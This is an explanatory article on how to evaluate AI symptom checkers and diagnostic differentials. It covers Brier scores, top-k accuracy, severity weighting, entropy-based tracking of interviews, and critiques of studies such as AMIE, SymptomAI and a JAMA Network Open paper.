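Some systems attach a probability to each diagnosis. "Giant cell arteritis, 10%" and "giant cell arteritis, 50%" should lead a reader to different actions, but none of the measures so far distinguishes them if the order stays the same. The Brier score does:

Brier score = Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the true diagnosis and 0 for every other one. The score runs from 0, for complete confidence in the true diagnosis, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong one.

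Suppose System A gives its five diagnoses probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, with the last 10% for giant cell arteritis, the correct diagnosis. Its score is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.06, of which 0.81 comes from the low probability for giant cell arteritis. If System B gives giant cell arteritis 50% and its other four diagnoses 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it scores 0.32.

A single case is weak evidence about the quality of a system's probabilities, because a diagnosis with a true probability of 10% should still turn out to be correct one time in ten. Over many cases, a system gets its best average Brier score by reporting its actual probability estimates. If a condition is present in 30% of similar patients, a system that reports 30% will score better in the long run than one that inflates the figure to 60%.

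Shortcuts in scoring can remove this property. Brodeur and colleagues tracked AMIE's confidence during its interviews by adding up the probabilities of all entries that counted as correct and taking the squared error of the sum. This score doesn't depend on how a system divides the rest of its probability among the wrong diagnoses, so it rewards exaggeration when there are three or more candidates. A system whose honest probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% gets a better average score by stating about 61%, 35% and 3%. This does no harm in a study of a system that wasn't trained on the score, but a developer shouldn't optimise for it.

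### The length of the list

The AMIE clinic study shows how much a score can depend on k, the length of the list being scored. Brodeur and colleagues published AMIE's accuracy for every k from one to ten, counting near matches as correct.

| First k entries | Patients whose diagnosis is included (of 98) | Top-k accuracy | Patients added by the last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 56.1% | 55 |
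| 2 | 68 | 69.4% | 13 |
| 3 | 73 | 74.5% | 5 |
| 4 | 78 | 79.6% | 5 |
| 5 | 83 | 84.7% | 5 |
| 6 | 85 | 86.7% | 2 |
| 7 | 88 | 89.8% | 3 |
| 8 to 10 | 88 | 89.8% | 0 |

The study's headline figure of 90% is therefore a top-7 accuracy. AMIE's top-5 accuracy, which can be compared with another system's top-5 accuracy, was 84.7%, and its leading suggestion was right 56.1% of the time. The last column also gives the mean reciprocal rank, which Brodeur and colleagues don't report. It is (55/1 + 13/2 + 5/3 + 5/4 + 5/5 + 2/6 + 3/7) / 98, or 0.68.

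An early test of GPT-3, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Differential-Diagnosis Lists Generated by Generative Pretrained Transformer 3 Chatbot*, found a similar rise in accuracy as the list grew longer. The correct diagnosis was first on the model's list for more than 50% of vignettes, in the first five for more than 80%, and in the first ten for more than 90%. Even an outdated model can therefore reach 90% if its list is long enough.

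A longer list helps even a system with no medical knowledge, because wrong entries aren't penalized. DDXPlus contains 49 diseases, so a program that picked five at random would include the correct one about 10% of the time, and one that picked ten would include it about 20% of the time. A program that always listed the ten most common diseases would do better still, without asking the patient anything.

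Several of the more sophisticated measures also don't penalize wrong diagnoses added to the end of a list. If System A added ten wrong diagnoses to the end of its headache list, its reciprocal rank would still be 0.20 and its nDCG 0.74. Only precision and F1 would change, with precision falling from 0.60 to 0.20 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.32.

A longer list gives the reader more to go through. If every AMIE list had at least seven entries, showing the 98 patients seven entries instead of three would add 392 entries and include the right diagnosis for 15 more patients, or about one additional success for every 26 added entries. By comparison, adding the second entry produced one additional success for every 7.5 added entries.

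A doctor can dismiss most of those extra entries at a glance. Patients often can't, as Bean and colleagues found when participants did little better than chance at choosing among two or three suggestions. The physicians who supervised AMIE's chats also raised broad lists in complex cases as a possible problem, along with the risk of feeding health anxiety. If a checker shows its users three diagnoses, its maker should report top-3 accuracy. The full curve is better still, because it lets readers choose their own k. (A comparison with doctors, who tend to write shorter lists, needs lists of equal length for the same reason.)

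### Weighting dangerous conditions

Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave every disease in DDXPlus a severity level but treated them all as equally important in their experiments. They noted that doctors ask questions specifically to rule out severe diseases. Several later tests do factor severity into the score.

The most direct way is to give each condition a weight. *MedConsultBench* (2026) defines a severity-weighted diagnostic score, which for one case is

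score = Σ w(d) × α(r(d)) / highest possible total

The sum covers the reference conditions that the system listed. The weight w(d) is larger for more severe conditions, r(d) is the condition's place on the list, and α is a discount for lower places. With the same logarithmic discount as in nDCG, and a weight of 1 for the two harmless headaches, the example comes out like this:

| Weight of giant cell arteritis and subdural haematoma | System A | System B |
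|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Raising the weight from 2 to 3 makes B the better system instead of A, and few clinicians could justify choosing one weight over the other. A principled weight would reflect the harm prevented by listing a diagnosis, but that depends on whether the user reads the entry and acts on it, which evaluators rarely know. Evaluators should therefore report weighted scores for a range of weights and say whether the better system changes.

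The ideal list in *MedConsultBench* also ranks conditions by weight, so a system gets full marks only if it places subdural haematoma above tension-type headache. This order is a poor guide to what the patient probably has. It might be reasonable for a list that only doctors read, but a patient at home will probably assume the first entry is the most likely.

Modest weights may also change very little. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) gives severe diseases a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 1, and measures how much of the weighted reference a list leaves out at fixed lengths from one to fifteen. At five diagnoses, ranking by probability gave an omission score of 0.615 with the language model Qwen. Multiplying each probability by its weight before ranking lowered this only to 0.591, probably because a severe disease with a probability of 3% still ranks low after doubling. The paper's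 proposed method, which ranks by a separate safety estimate, cut omissions by a further 31–32%. Fixing the length was sound, because a system could otherwise reduce its omissions by listing more diagnoses.

*ClinDEF* (2025) takes a stricter approach. It awards up to 10 points for a differential but 0 if the system fails to consider the most dangerous diagnosis for the symptom, such as subarachnoid haemorrhage for a headache. Both example systems would score 0, which exposes a dangerous omission but hides every difference between the two lists. The rubric is also inconsistent, because elsewhere it gives 6 points to a list of two diagnoses without a must-not-miss condition, and fewer than 3 points to one that misses a "red flag" disease.

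*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* has a more careful version of the rule, which gives a differential the lowest of five marks if it misses a critical diagnosis or a dangerous mimic "despite evidence available at this decision point". If the 70-year-old had mentioned a recent fall, a differential without subdural haematoma would get the lowest mark. Each case has its own scoring key, which lists the dangerous conditions and the acceptable alternatives. Writing these keys takes more work than using a fixed table of weights, but danger depends on the patient as well as the disease. For example, giant cell arteritis should be on the key for a 70-year-old with a new headache, but not for a 25-year-old with the same symptom.

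Any reward for listing dangerous diagnoses also encourages false alarms. *EarlyDx* (2026) measured this for six time-critical diagnoses in hospital emergency patients. A clinician found 78% of the cases with a precision of 44%. Three general-purpose models (Claude, GPT-5.5 and Nemotron-550B) found between 70% and 85%, but their precision was only 25–28%. In a random sample of 200 encounters, Claude raised an alarm in 46, while the records showed such a diagnosis in 14. Ordinary F1 did not show this pattern, and the researchers' own model ranked first on it.

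Some of those false alarms may have been clinically appropriate. When a doctor suspects a heart attack and rules it out, it doesn't appear among the recorded diagnoses, so a system that raised the same suspicion is penalised. *EarlyDx* acknowledges that scoring against recorded diagnoses "rewards silence" and suggests giving credit for diagnoses that a system marks as suspected. A reference differential avoids the problem if clinicians write it from the interview, because it includes suspected conditions such as subdural haematoma whether or not the patient turns out to have them.

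The best solution is probably to leave danger out of the main score and report it separately. Before the test, clinicians name the conditions that a list must not omit in each case. The evaluator then reports how many of these conditions each system missed at a fixed list length, and how often each system listed a dangerous condition that the clinicians thought unreasonable. In the headache case, each system missed one of the two conditions that the clinicians had named.

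A separate rate of dangerous misses may also depend less on the grader than accuracy does. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a test on real emergency patients with chest pain, compared a physician's grades for 400 diagnoses with an AI judge's grades before and after adjustments to its rubric. Accuracy changed by up to 12.5 points depending on who graded, because it depended heavily on what counted as close enough. The rate of dangerous misses changed by only 2.2 points, from 29.5% to 27.3%.

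### The 80% failure rate in *JAMA Network Open*

In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, language models scored much higher on final diagnoses than on differentials, and much of that gap comes from the scoring method. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all 21 models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

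*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all older than the models in use in December 2026. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off. Each model received the cases in stages, without an interview, and answered the Manual's questions at each stage. Medical students compared the answers with the Manual's answer key.

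The questions have fixed options, and more than one can be correct. For example, the Merck Manuals case *Weight loss and dizziness in a 29-year-old man* includes a question about which of the listed diagnoses "cannot be excluded based on history and physical examination". Rao and colleagues define the failure rate as "the proportion of questions not answered fully correctly", so a model failed a question if it missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. A headache list with all four reference conditions plus migraine would therefore fail, despite a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

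The rule is so strict that a model can judge most options correctly and still have a high failure rate. Peter Attia, a doctor who reviewed the study on his website, puts accuracy on differentials at around 75% when models get credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all six right 18% of the time (0.75⁶), which is a failure rate of 82%. With 90% accuracy per option, the failure rate would still be 47%.

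The press release compared a success rate for final diagnoses with this failure rate for differentials. Turned into success rates, its figures are over 90% and under 20%, a gap of more than 70 points. Marking both tasks in the same way gives a smaller gap:

- With all-or-nothing marking, HealthDay (2026) reports failure rates below 40% for final diagnoses and above 80% for differentials. The gap in success rates is therefore at least 40 points.
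- With partial credit, Rao and colleagues' regression puts final diagnoses 13 points above questions about diagnostic tests, and differentials 8 points below them. The gap is 21 points.

About 50 of the 70 points disappear when both tasks get partial credit. The remaining 21 points partly reflect missing information, since the differential questions come before the test results and the final-diagnosis questions come after. The same research group had found a similar gap with an early version of ChatGPT. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave a point for each correct decision and reported 60.3% for differentials and 76.9% for final diagnoses.

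Neither study can show how much of the gap is due to missing information, because the questions changed along with the information. Deciding which of several diagnoses remain possible might be harder than naming the one that fits best, even with every test result available. To isolate the effect of missing information, an evaluator would have to ask the same question, with the same options and scoring, before and after revealing the test results.

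The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, has a scoring problem of its own. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions) on the five axes of a radar chart, and divides the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. Geometrically, this is the average of the five products of neighbouring accuracies:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

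A model with the same accuracy a in every area scores a² on PrIME-LLM. Squaring alone would therefore turn the models' accuracy range of 0.81 to 0.90 into 0.66 to 0.81, about as wide as the actual PrIME-LLM range of 0.64 to 0.78. Rao and colleagues cite the wider range as evidence that their score reveals differences that ordinary accuracy hides, but the two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The score also depends on the order of the chart's axes. A model with perfect marks in three areas and 50% in two would score 0.65 if the weak areas were neighbours on the chart and 0.60 if they weren't. Susana Manso García, a family doctor quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), praised the study's design but noted that few others have validated the score.

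Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle too early on a single answer, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. They may be right, and this would be a serious fault in a symptom checker, but the failure rate can't establish it, because a model fails whether it ticks too many options or too few. Separate figures for precision and recall would show which mistake the models were making.

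## Measuring how questions narrow the list

The score of a final list doesn't show what the interview contributed. If the right diagnosis was already first after the patient's opening message, top-1 accuracy can be the same whether the questions that followed were good or useless. The simplest check is to score the list after the opening message and again at the end. Johri and colleagues did this with GPT-4, whose score rose from 13.3% to 26.4%. To find out which questions helped, an evaluator has to track how the list changes from turn to turn.

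### How an answer changes the probabilities

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence. Multiply each condition's probability by the chance that a patient with that condition would give the answer just heard, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

P(condition | answer) = P(condition) × P(answer | condition) / P(answer)

Suppose the opening message from the woman with pain under her right ribs leaves four possible conditions, and the symptom checker asks whether the pain spreads to her shoulder blade. The numbers in this example are invented.

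| Condition | Probability before | Patients who would say yes | Probability after yes | Probability after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstones | 40% | 90% | 68% | 9% |
| Ulcer | 30% | 20% | 11% | 51% |
| Strained muscle | 20% | 50% | 19% | 21% |
| Pneumonia | 10% | 10% | 2% | 19% |
| Entropy of the list | 1.85 bits | | 1.30 bits | 1.73 bits |

For gallstones, the product is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The other three products are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.01, so the overall chance of a yes is 0.53. The probability of gallstones after a yes is therefore 0.36 / 0.53, or 68%.

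The bottom row measures how undecided the list is. For conditions with probabilities p,

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one condition is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. The opening list has an entropy of 1.85 bits because its four probabilities are somewhat uneven.

The answer is unknown before the question is asked, so the expected entropy is an average over both possible answers, 0.53 × 1.30 + 0.47 × 1.73 = 1.50 bits. The expected information gain is the drop from the starting entropy, 1.85 − 1.50, or about 0.35 bits. A yes/no question can provide at most 1 bit, and one that all four groups of patients would answer in the same way provides none.

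A program with all these rates could compute the gain for every possible question and select the one with the largest gain. An LLM normally generates only its next question, but if it also outputs probabilities after every turn, an evaluator can calculate the entropy of its list each time.

Choosing questions by information gain ignores how dangerous each condition is, which is a serious drawback in medicine. Suppose a heart attack has a 1% probability on the list. Even a question that settled whether the patient was having one would gain at most 0.08 bits, less than a quarter of what the shoulder-blade question gains. A symptom checker that always asked the most informative question might never ask about tightness in the chest.

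### Why a falling entropy can mislead

Now suppose the woman is having a heart attack, which isn't on the list. Her pain does spread to the shoulder blade, so she says yes, and the entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.30 bits. (If she had said no, it would still have fallen, to 1.73.) The system then asks whether the pain gets worse when she twists or reaches. Suppose 90% of people with a strained muscle would answer yes, as would 30% of those with pneumonia and 10% of those with gallstones or an ulcer. She says no, so the probability of gallstones rises to 82% and the entropy drops to 0.86 bits.

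Two sensible questions, answered truthfully, have removed more than half of the measured uncertainty without bringing the list any closer to the correct diagnosis. The calculation divides 100% among the listed conditions, so an answer that counts against some of them raises the probabilities of the others, even if they are all wrong.

Adding an entry for "something else" helps only to a limited extent, because its probability rises only when the answers fit the named conditions badly. Here they fit gallstones well. If the entry starts at 10%, and patients with an unlisted condition are as likely to say yes as no to each question, these two answers reduce it to 7%.

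Entropy can also rise for a good reason. If an unexpected answer moves the probabilities of two conditions from 90% and 10% to 50% each, entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, but the answer has shown that the leading diagnosis was less certain than it seemed.

When there is a reference diagnosis, an evaluator can do better by tracking the probability of that diagnosis alone:

information about the true condition = log₂ (probability after / probability before)

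The woman's yes to the first question scores +0.76 bits if she has gallstones, but −1.41 bits if she has an ulcer, because then it lowered the probability of the true condition. If the probabilities are right, this measure averages 0.35 bits over all patients and answers, the same as before. It is undefined when the true condition is missing from the list, so those turns need a separate count.

### AMIE's confidence, turn by turn

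The AMIE clinic study offers the best evidence so far on how questions narrow the list with real patients. AMIE kept a working differential throughout each chat, so Brodeur and colleagues could score it at every turn. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the diagnoses and the probability AMIE had attached to each. An auto-rater built on the same model was given the final diagnosis, marked every entry right or wrong, and rated the whole list on the Bond/Graber scale. The results gave turn-by-turn curves for confidence in the first diagnosis, entropy, top-3 accuracy and a squared-error score.

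They drew the curves separately for successful and unsuccessful conversations. A conversation was successful if clinicians had judged the first diagnosis on the final list to be correct, as they had for 55 of the 98. The other 43 counted as unsuccessful, though in 33 of them the right diagnosis, or a near match, was further down the list.

AMIE's list was often accurate very early in the conversation. Accuracy improved further in successful conversations as the patient supplied more information, but was about the same at the end as at the start in unsuccessful ones. AMIE's stated confidence rose and its entropy fell in both groups, with no significant difference in entropy between them.

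Part of the contrast in accuracy follows from how the researchers sorted the conversations. They counted a chat as successful if AMIE moved the right diagnosis up to first place during it, so the successful group was likely to show improvement. The confidence result doesn't have this problem, because the chats weren't sorted by confidence, but it has others. With groups of 55 and 43 chats, a modest difference could go undetected. The curves also mix two versions of Gemini, and a Gemini model graded the turns. Finally, AMIE's instructions for testing its hypotheses included improving its confidence, which may explain some of the rise.

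#### Confidence as a reason to stop

A developer might want a symptom checker to stop asking questions when the probability of its top-ranked diagnosis reaches, say, 80%, or when the entropy drops below some level. If other systems behave like AMIE, such a rule would end good and bad interviews at about the same point. It could lead the software to settle on a diagnosis before the evidence justifies it, which doctors call premature closure.

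An evaluator with a list for every turn can easily test whether a particular system's stated confidence helps decide when to stop, by replaying old interviews under rules that stop them earlier. For each confidence threshold, the evaluator calculates how many questions the system would have asked on average and how often its list would have been right, then compares that accuracy with the result of stopping every interview after that same number of questions. If the threshold does no better than the fixed number, the stated confidence does not help decide when to stop. The evaluator can also check whether interviews that stop at 80% confidence have the right diagnosis in first place about 80% of the time.

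A list that has stopped changing isn't a reliable signal either, because a system that asks only about its top-ranked diagnosis will rarely get an answer that could change the list.

### SymptomAI's five ways of interviewing

Replaying AMIE's chats can't show what different questions would have revealed. That requires interviewing comparable people in different ways, which SymptomAI did by randomly assigning participants to five versions, or arms.

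| Arm | Who chooses the questions | When the list appears |
|---|---|---|
| User-guided | The user leads, and the model responds as it normally would | At no fixed point |
| Fixed questions | The prompt lists standard history questions | At the end, after at most six turns |
| Flexible questions | The model collects the same information in its own words and can skip what is irrelevant | At the end, after at most six turns |
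| Free, with a live list | The model | After every turn, for at most six turns |
| Free, with a final list | The model | At the end |

In the last four arms, the model could ask at most two questions at a time. (The prompt for the fixed arm refers to ten questions but lists eight.)

In their blog post, Breda and colleagues call the user-guided arm the status quo for people who consult chatbots. The model in that arm could still ask questions. The published conversation with the participant who had Hashimoto's disease appears to come from this arm, though the paper doesn't specify. The participant typed "Fatigue". In one message, the model asked how long it had lasted, whether it was constant, how severe it was and what other symptoms the participant had. The participant replied "Headache". After one more exchange, the model named several broad groups of possible causes, including thyroid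 disorders, and finished without a ranked list.

Based on clinicians' ratings of the lists, each of the four interviewing arms had significantly higher top-5 accuracy than the user-guided arm. The p-values were 0.003 for fixed questions, below 0.001 for flexible questions, 0.003 for free questions with a live list and 0.022 for free questions with a final list. The last difference would not be significant after the usual correction for four comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The overall result, that interviewing gives higher accuracy than letting the user lead, is much more secure.

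#### How large the advantage was

Breda and colleagues report that the interviewing arms averaged "27.57% higher accuracy" than the user-guided arm, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. The two arms with scripted questions reached 77.5% together and the two free arms 72.1%, so the four averaged about 75%. The user-guided arm therefore scored about 47% if the advantage is in points, or about 59% if it is relative.

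The p-values suggest that the reported difference is in percentage points. If the comparison figure were 59%, the free arms would have been only 13 or 14 points ahead. With about 100 people in each arm, that gap would give a p-value of around 0.05, and the reported values for those two arms are clearly lower. The percentage-point reading implies a gap of 25 points, which is large enough to explain the reported values. With arms of equal size, it would give even smaller p-values, which suggests that the user-guided arm contributed fewer cases than the others.

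This would make sense, because the researchers prioritized conversations that ended with a list when they selected cases for the clinicians. The user-guided prompt did not reliably produce one. For a separate comparison using the auto-rater, they had a model write a list afterwards for each user-guided chat without one. They don't say how many chats needed this, or whether any chats without a list counted as failures in the clinicians' comparison.

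Counting missing lists as wrong could have a large effect. Suppose that 20 of every 100 user-guided chats had no list and counted as wrong, and that 59% of the other 80 lists contained the diagnosis. The user-guided arm's accuracy would then be 47%. If the missing lists had been as good as the rest, it would have been 59%, and the advantage of interviewing would shrink from about 28 points to 16. A chat that ends without a list does fail the user, but one extra line in the prompt could fix that without improving the questions. To measure the questions alone, an evaluator should have the same model write a final list from every transcript, using the same prompt.

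Another selection effect may have worked in the opposite direction. The study filtered out nearly empty conversations, which would have removed some of the worst failures from the arm where users led the conversation if those users more often said too little.

#### Scripted or free questions

The difference between scripted questioning (77.5%) and free questioning (72.1%) was not significant (p = 0.235). Breda and colleagues describe the two as comparable, but the data are too imprecise to show that. With roughly 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favour of free questioning to about 14 in favour of scripted questioning, so the result is compatible with a real ten-point advantage for the script.

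The arms also differed in how the model was told to rank diagnoses. The prompts for the free arms included an instruction to prioritise "specificity over prevalence", meaning to favour the condition that best explained the combination of symptoms, even if it was less common. This is questionable advice for everyday complaints, most of which have common causes. If the free arms really did worse, the reason may be the ranking of diagnoses rather than the questions.

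The two free arms also do not isolate the effect of showing the user a list at every turn, because the version with a live list had a limit of six turns, while the printed prompt for the other has no limit.

#### Newer models on old transcripts

All of these results come from Gemini 2.0 Flash. To test whether they hold for later Gemini models, Breda and colleagues removed the lists from the transcripts and had those models write new ones, which the auto-rater then scored. Accuracy improved only slightly with newer and larger models.

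This tests how well a model reasons from a finished interview. As the researchers acknowledge, it can't test how well a model conducts one, because the newer models had to work with whatever Gemini 2.0 Flash had asked. The researchers also made 1,509 of the 2,737 transcripts by rearranging answers to a fixed survey to look like a chat.

If a much better model writes only slightly better lists from the same transcripts, the transcripts may lack facts that nobody asked for, although errors in the reported diagnoses would also hold the scores down. To separate interviewing skill from reasoning skill, an evaluator can have models A and B each interview comparable patients, then have both models write a list from every transcript. B is the better interviewer if both models write better lists from its transcripts, and the better reasoner if it writes better lists than A from both sets of transcripts.

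### When more questions stop helping

Six turns were enough for SymptomAI to beat user-guided chats, but the study didn't test other numbers of turns. AgentClinic, a simulated clinic, varied the number of turns with GPT-4 as the doctor.

| Exchanges allowed | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 38% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 25 | 48% |
| 30 | 43% |

*AgentClinic* attributes part of the low scores to conversations in which the doctor never gave a diagnosis, so the rise from 10 to 20 exchanges is weaker evidence for longer interviews than it appears. Running out of time without answering is a different problem from answering wrongly, and requiring a list of diagnoses before the last exchange may be enough to fix it. Evaluators should report missing and wrong diagnoses separately.

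The decline after 20 exchanges is less certain. With 215 cases, chance alone could move each figure by nearly seven points either way. (AgentClinic gives a margin of 3.3 points for GPT-4, which is about one standard error.) The drop from 52% to 48% is therefore very weak evidence of a real decline, and the drop to 43% is only suggestive. The researchers think GPT-4 may have struggled as the conversation grew longer. Newer models handle long texts better, so the best number of turns for GPT-4 does not reliably predict the best number for them.

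The researchers also read a sample of the conversations and measured coverage, the share of the relevant facts in each case that the doctor had uncovered. It averaged 67% overall, 72% in cases with a correct diagnosis and 63% in the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but it's small and may reflect the difficulty of the cases, since the facts in harder cases may also be harder to uncover. Coverage also counts every fact equally, though one decisive fact can be more useful for a diagnosis than several routine ones.

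A system cannot learn every relevant fact by asking questions. Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, gave 22 models the facts of 104 complex cases in three stages. The first stage contained the complaint, history, vital signs and physical examination. The second added basic blood tests and imaging, and the third added more specialised tests. The best result was a correct diagnosis in 42.2% of cases at the first stage, 55.9% at the second and 83.3% at the third. But on 60 common cases, the best models named the right diagnosis in 98.3% of cases at the first stage.

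Dinc and colleagues gave the models each batch of facts, so the study didn't test how well the models ask questions. The steep rise was also partly due to the study's design, because the researchers arranged the cases so that the evidence would support the diagnosis by the final stage. But the first stage gives a rough idea of how close a conversation can get to the diagnosis in cases like these. It includes an examination, which a chatbot can't perform, and the best of 22 models was still wrong more often than right at that stage. For such a patient, a good interview ends when the system says that the next step is a test, but an evaluation that scores only the diagnosis gives no credit for this.

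### Scoring the questions themselves

*ClinDEF* tries to distinguish thorough interviews from lucky ones that end with the same diagnosis. It generates synthetic patients from a database of diseases and symptoms, and the model under test has up to 15 turns to ask questions, order tests and give its diagnosis. Besides accuracy, *ClinDEF* reports the number of turns and how many findings were positive (the patient had the symptom, or the test was abnormal) or negative. The positive hit rate is the share of findings that were positive.

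Among the 15 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 72.9%, with an average of 6.6 turns. GPT-4.1-mini was nearly as accurate at 71.7% but took 8.3 turns. It collected more findings than any other model, 8.0 positive and 4.6 negative, for a hit rate (the share of findings that were positive) of 63%. DeepSeek-R1 took 3.9 turns and had an accuracy of 63.4%. The models also differ in medical knowledge, so this comparison can't show that DeepSeek-R1 would have done better if it had asked more questions.

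The hit rate is a doubtful measure of good questioning. ClinDEF treats fewer negative findings as better, but a no can be as informative as a yes. In the rib-pain example, a no to the shoulder-blade question would have lowered the probability of gallstones from 40% to 9%. Doctors ask about many warning signs hoping the answer is no. A system could get a perfect hit rate by asking only about symptoms it already expected the patient to have, but people who ask questions this way tend to confirm their mistaken diagnoses.

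ClinDEF also has a panel of five language models grade each conversation on a rubric. The highest score for completeness of the history was only 3.8 out of 10, and it went to Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the lowest diagnostic accuracy (48.3%). No model scored above about 4 out of 10 for acknowledging uncertainty, because nearly all gave definite diagnoses on incomplete evidence. Such contrasts are hard to see in the rubric's total score, where 30 of the 100 points are for the correct diagnosis, so the separate scores are more useful for judging the questions.

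Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *MTDiag*, propose measures aimed more directly at bad interviewing. They map each question to the diseases it bears on, using a large medical vocabulary. This allows them to define:

- **Symptom elicitation:** whether the questions covered the symptoms that distinguish the diagnosis the system reached.
- **Reliability:** credit for a correct diagnosis only if the questioning was good enough to support it, so that a lucky guess earns nothing.
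- **Anchoring:** whether all the questions concerned a single candidate.
- **Premature closure:** whether the system committed itself before it had enough evidence.

Their example is giant cell arteritis, which is also the condition of the 70-year-old with the new headache. One interviewer asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing, and vision loss. The other asks about stress, screens and migraine, and never considers the arteries. A top-k score would separate the two interviewers only if their lists differed, but the questions alone show that the second could have found the disease only by luck.

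The definitions need more work. Every question from the good interviewer points to giant cell arteritis, so the anchoring measure, if applied literally, would count against that interview too. Symptom elicitation has the opposite weakness because it depends on the diagnosis reached. A system that asks all the right questions about migraine and then wrongly settles on that diagnosis could score well. The *MTDiag* poster reports no model results, so nobody can yet say how often these problems would matter. One remedy would be to credit each question that helps distinguish between two conditions in a reference differential.

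### What to log at each turn

Most of these measures are impossible to reconstruct from a final list. An evaluator should therefore record five things while the interviews are running.

1. **The list.** Ask for the same number of diagnoses after every turn, starting with the opening message. If the symptom checker doesn't normally produce a list until the end, request it in a separate copy of the conversation, because having to write one may change what the system asks next.

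2. **Its probabilities.** Use the same wording each time, and say whether they should add up to 100% or leave room for conditions that aren't listed. Note whether the system stated the numbers itself or another model extracted them from its notes.

3. **The facts elicited.** Before the test, clinicians list the facts that matter in each case. The log then shows which ones the patient volunteered, which ones came out in answer to a question, and which ones the system asked about without getting a usable reply.

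4. **The warning signs asked about.** These need their own checklist for each kind of complaint, since neither entropy nor the hit rate gives them enough weight. A question counts whether the patient answers yes or no.

5. **The reason for stopping.** The system may have reached a turn limit or a confidence threshold, decided for itself that it knew enough, or concluded that the patient needed an examination. The user may also have left. Only some of these can be premature closure, and an accuracy figure mixes them all together.

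For the woman with pain under her ribs, the log would look like this.

| Turn | New fact | First diagnosis | Entropy | Warning signs asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Pain under the right ribs since last night | Gallstones, 40% | 1.85 bits | None |
| 1 | Spreads to the shoulder blade | Gallstones, 68% | 1.30 bits | None |
| 2 | No worse when twisting or reaching | Gallstones, 82% | 0.86 bits | None |
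| Stop | Reason: confidence above 80% | | | |

The last column shows that the system stopped without asking about chest tightness, breathlessness or sweating, any of which might have put a heart attack on the list. Judged only by the confidence and entropy columns, the system appears to make steady progress.

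## Comparing the system with clinicians

A symptom checker that lists the right diagnosis in 70% of cases may be excellent or mediocre, depending on how often doctors would have listed it in the same cases. Evaluators have made this comparison in three main ways, which differ in how much the doctor can find out about the patient.

| What the clinician does | What the comparison can show | What it leaves open |
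|---|---|---|
| Reads the system's transcript and writes a list | Who draws the better conclusions from that transcript | Whether the clinician would have asked better questions |
| Interviews the same patient by text | Who interviews and diagnoses better in a chat window | How the clinician would do with a voice, a face and an examination |
| Sees the patient in practice | Whether the system's list is as good as the one from ordinary care | Why, since the two sides had different information |

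Most comparisons so far have used fixed written material. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, mostly of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and rated 20 of them as having a high risk of bias. None of the studies used a model to diagnose patients in real time.

### Reading the same transcript

SymptomAI's comparison used three family physicians in rotation. For each of the 517 conversations, two of them wrote lists of possible diagnoses from the redacted transcript. The third ranked their lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who had written each one or what diagnosis the participant had reported.

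The raters put SymptomAI's list first in about 54% of cases, a figure calculated from the odds ratio of 2.34 that Breda and colleagues report. Chance alone would give a third. The raters then learned the reported diagnosis and marked where it appeared on each list. SymptomAI's top-5 accuracy was higher, with an odds ratio of 2.56.

The ranking was blind, but it measures which list a doctor finds most convincing, which may not be the correct one. The accuracy result uses the diagnosis, but Breda and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the raters were still blind. They say in the results section that the raters were, but in the appendix's step-by-step account they describe the raters learning which list was SymptomAI's before scoring accuracy. Both results favour the system, which is reassuring. A fourth physician could have removed the doubt by scoring accuracy blind.

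#### How the paired test works

Both sides diagnosed the same cases, so the right test is a paired one. Suppose 100 cases turn out like this.

| | Clinician's list has the diagnosis | Clinician's list lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| System's list has the diagnosis | 55 | 18 |
| System's list lacks it | 7 | 20 |

The system is right in 73 of the 100 cases and the clinician in 62. In 18 cases only the system is right, and in 7 only the clinician is. McNemar's test uses just these 25 cases, because the 75 in which both were right or both were wrong can't show who is better. If you tossed a coin 25 times, the results would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 7, in either direction, 4.3% of the time, so the p-value is 0.043. A test that treated the results as coming from two separate groups of 100 patients would give a p-value of about 0.10, because it would ignore that some cases are hard for everyone.

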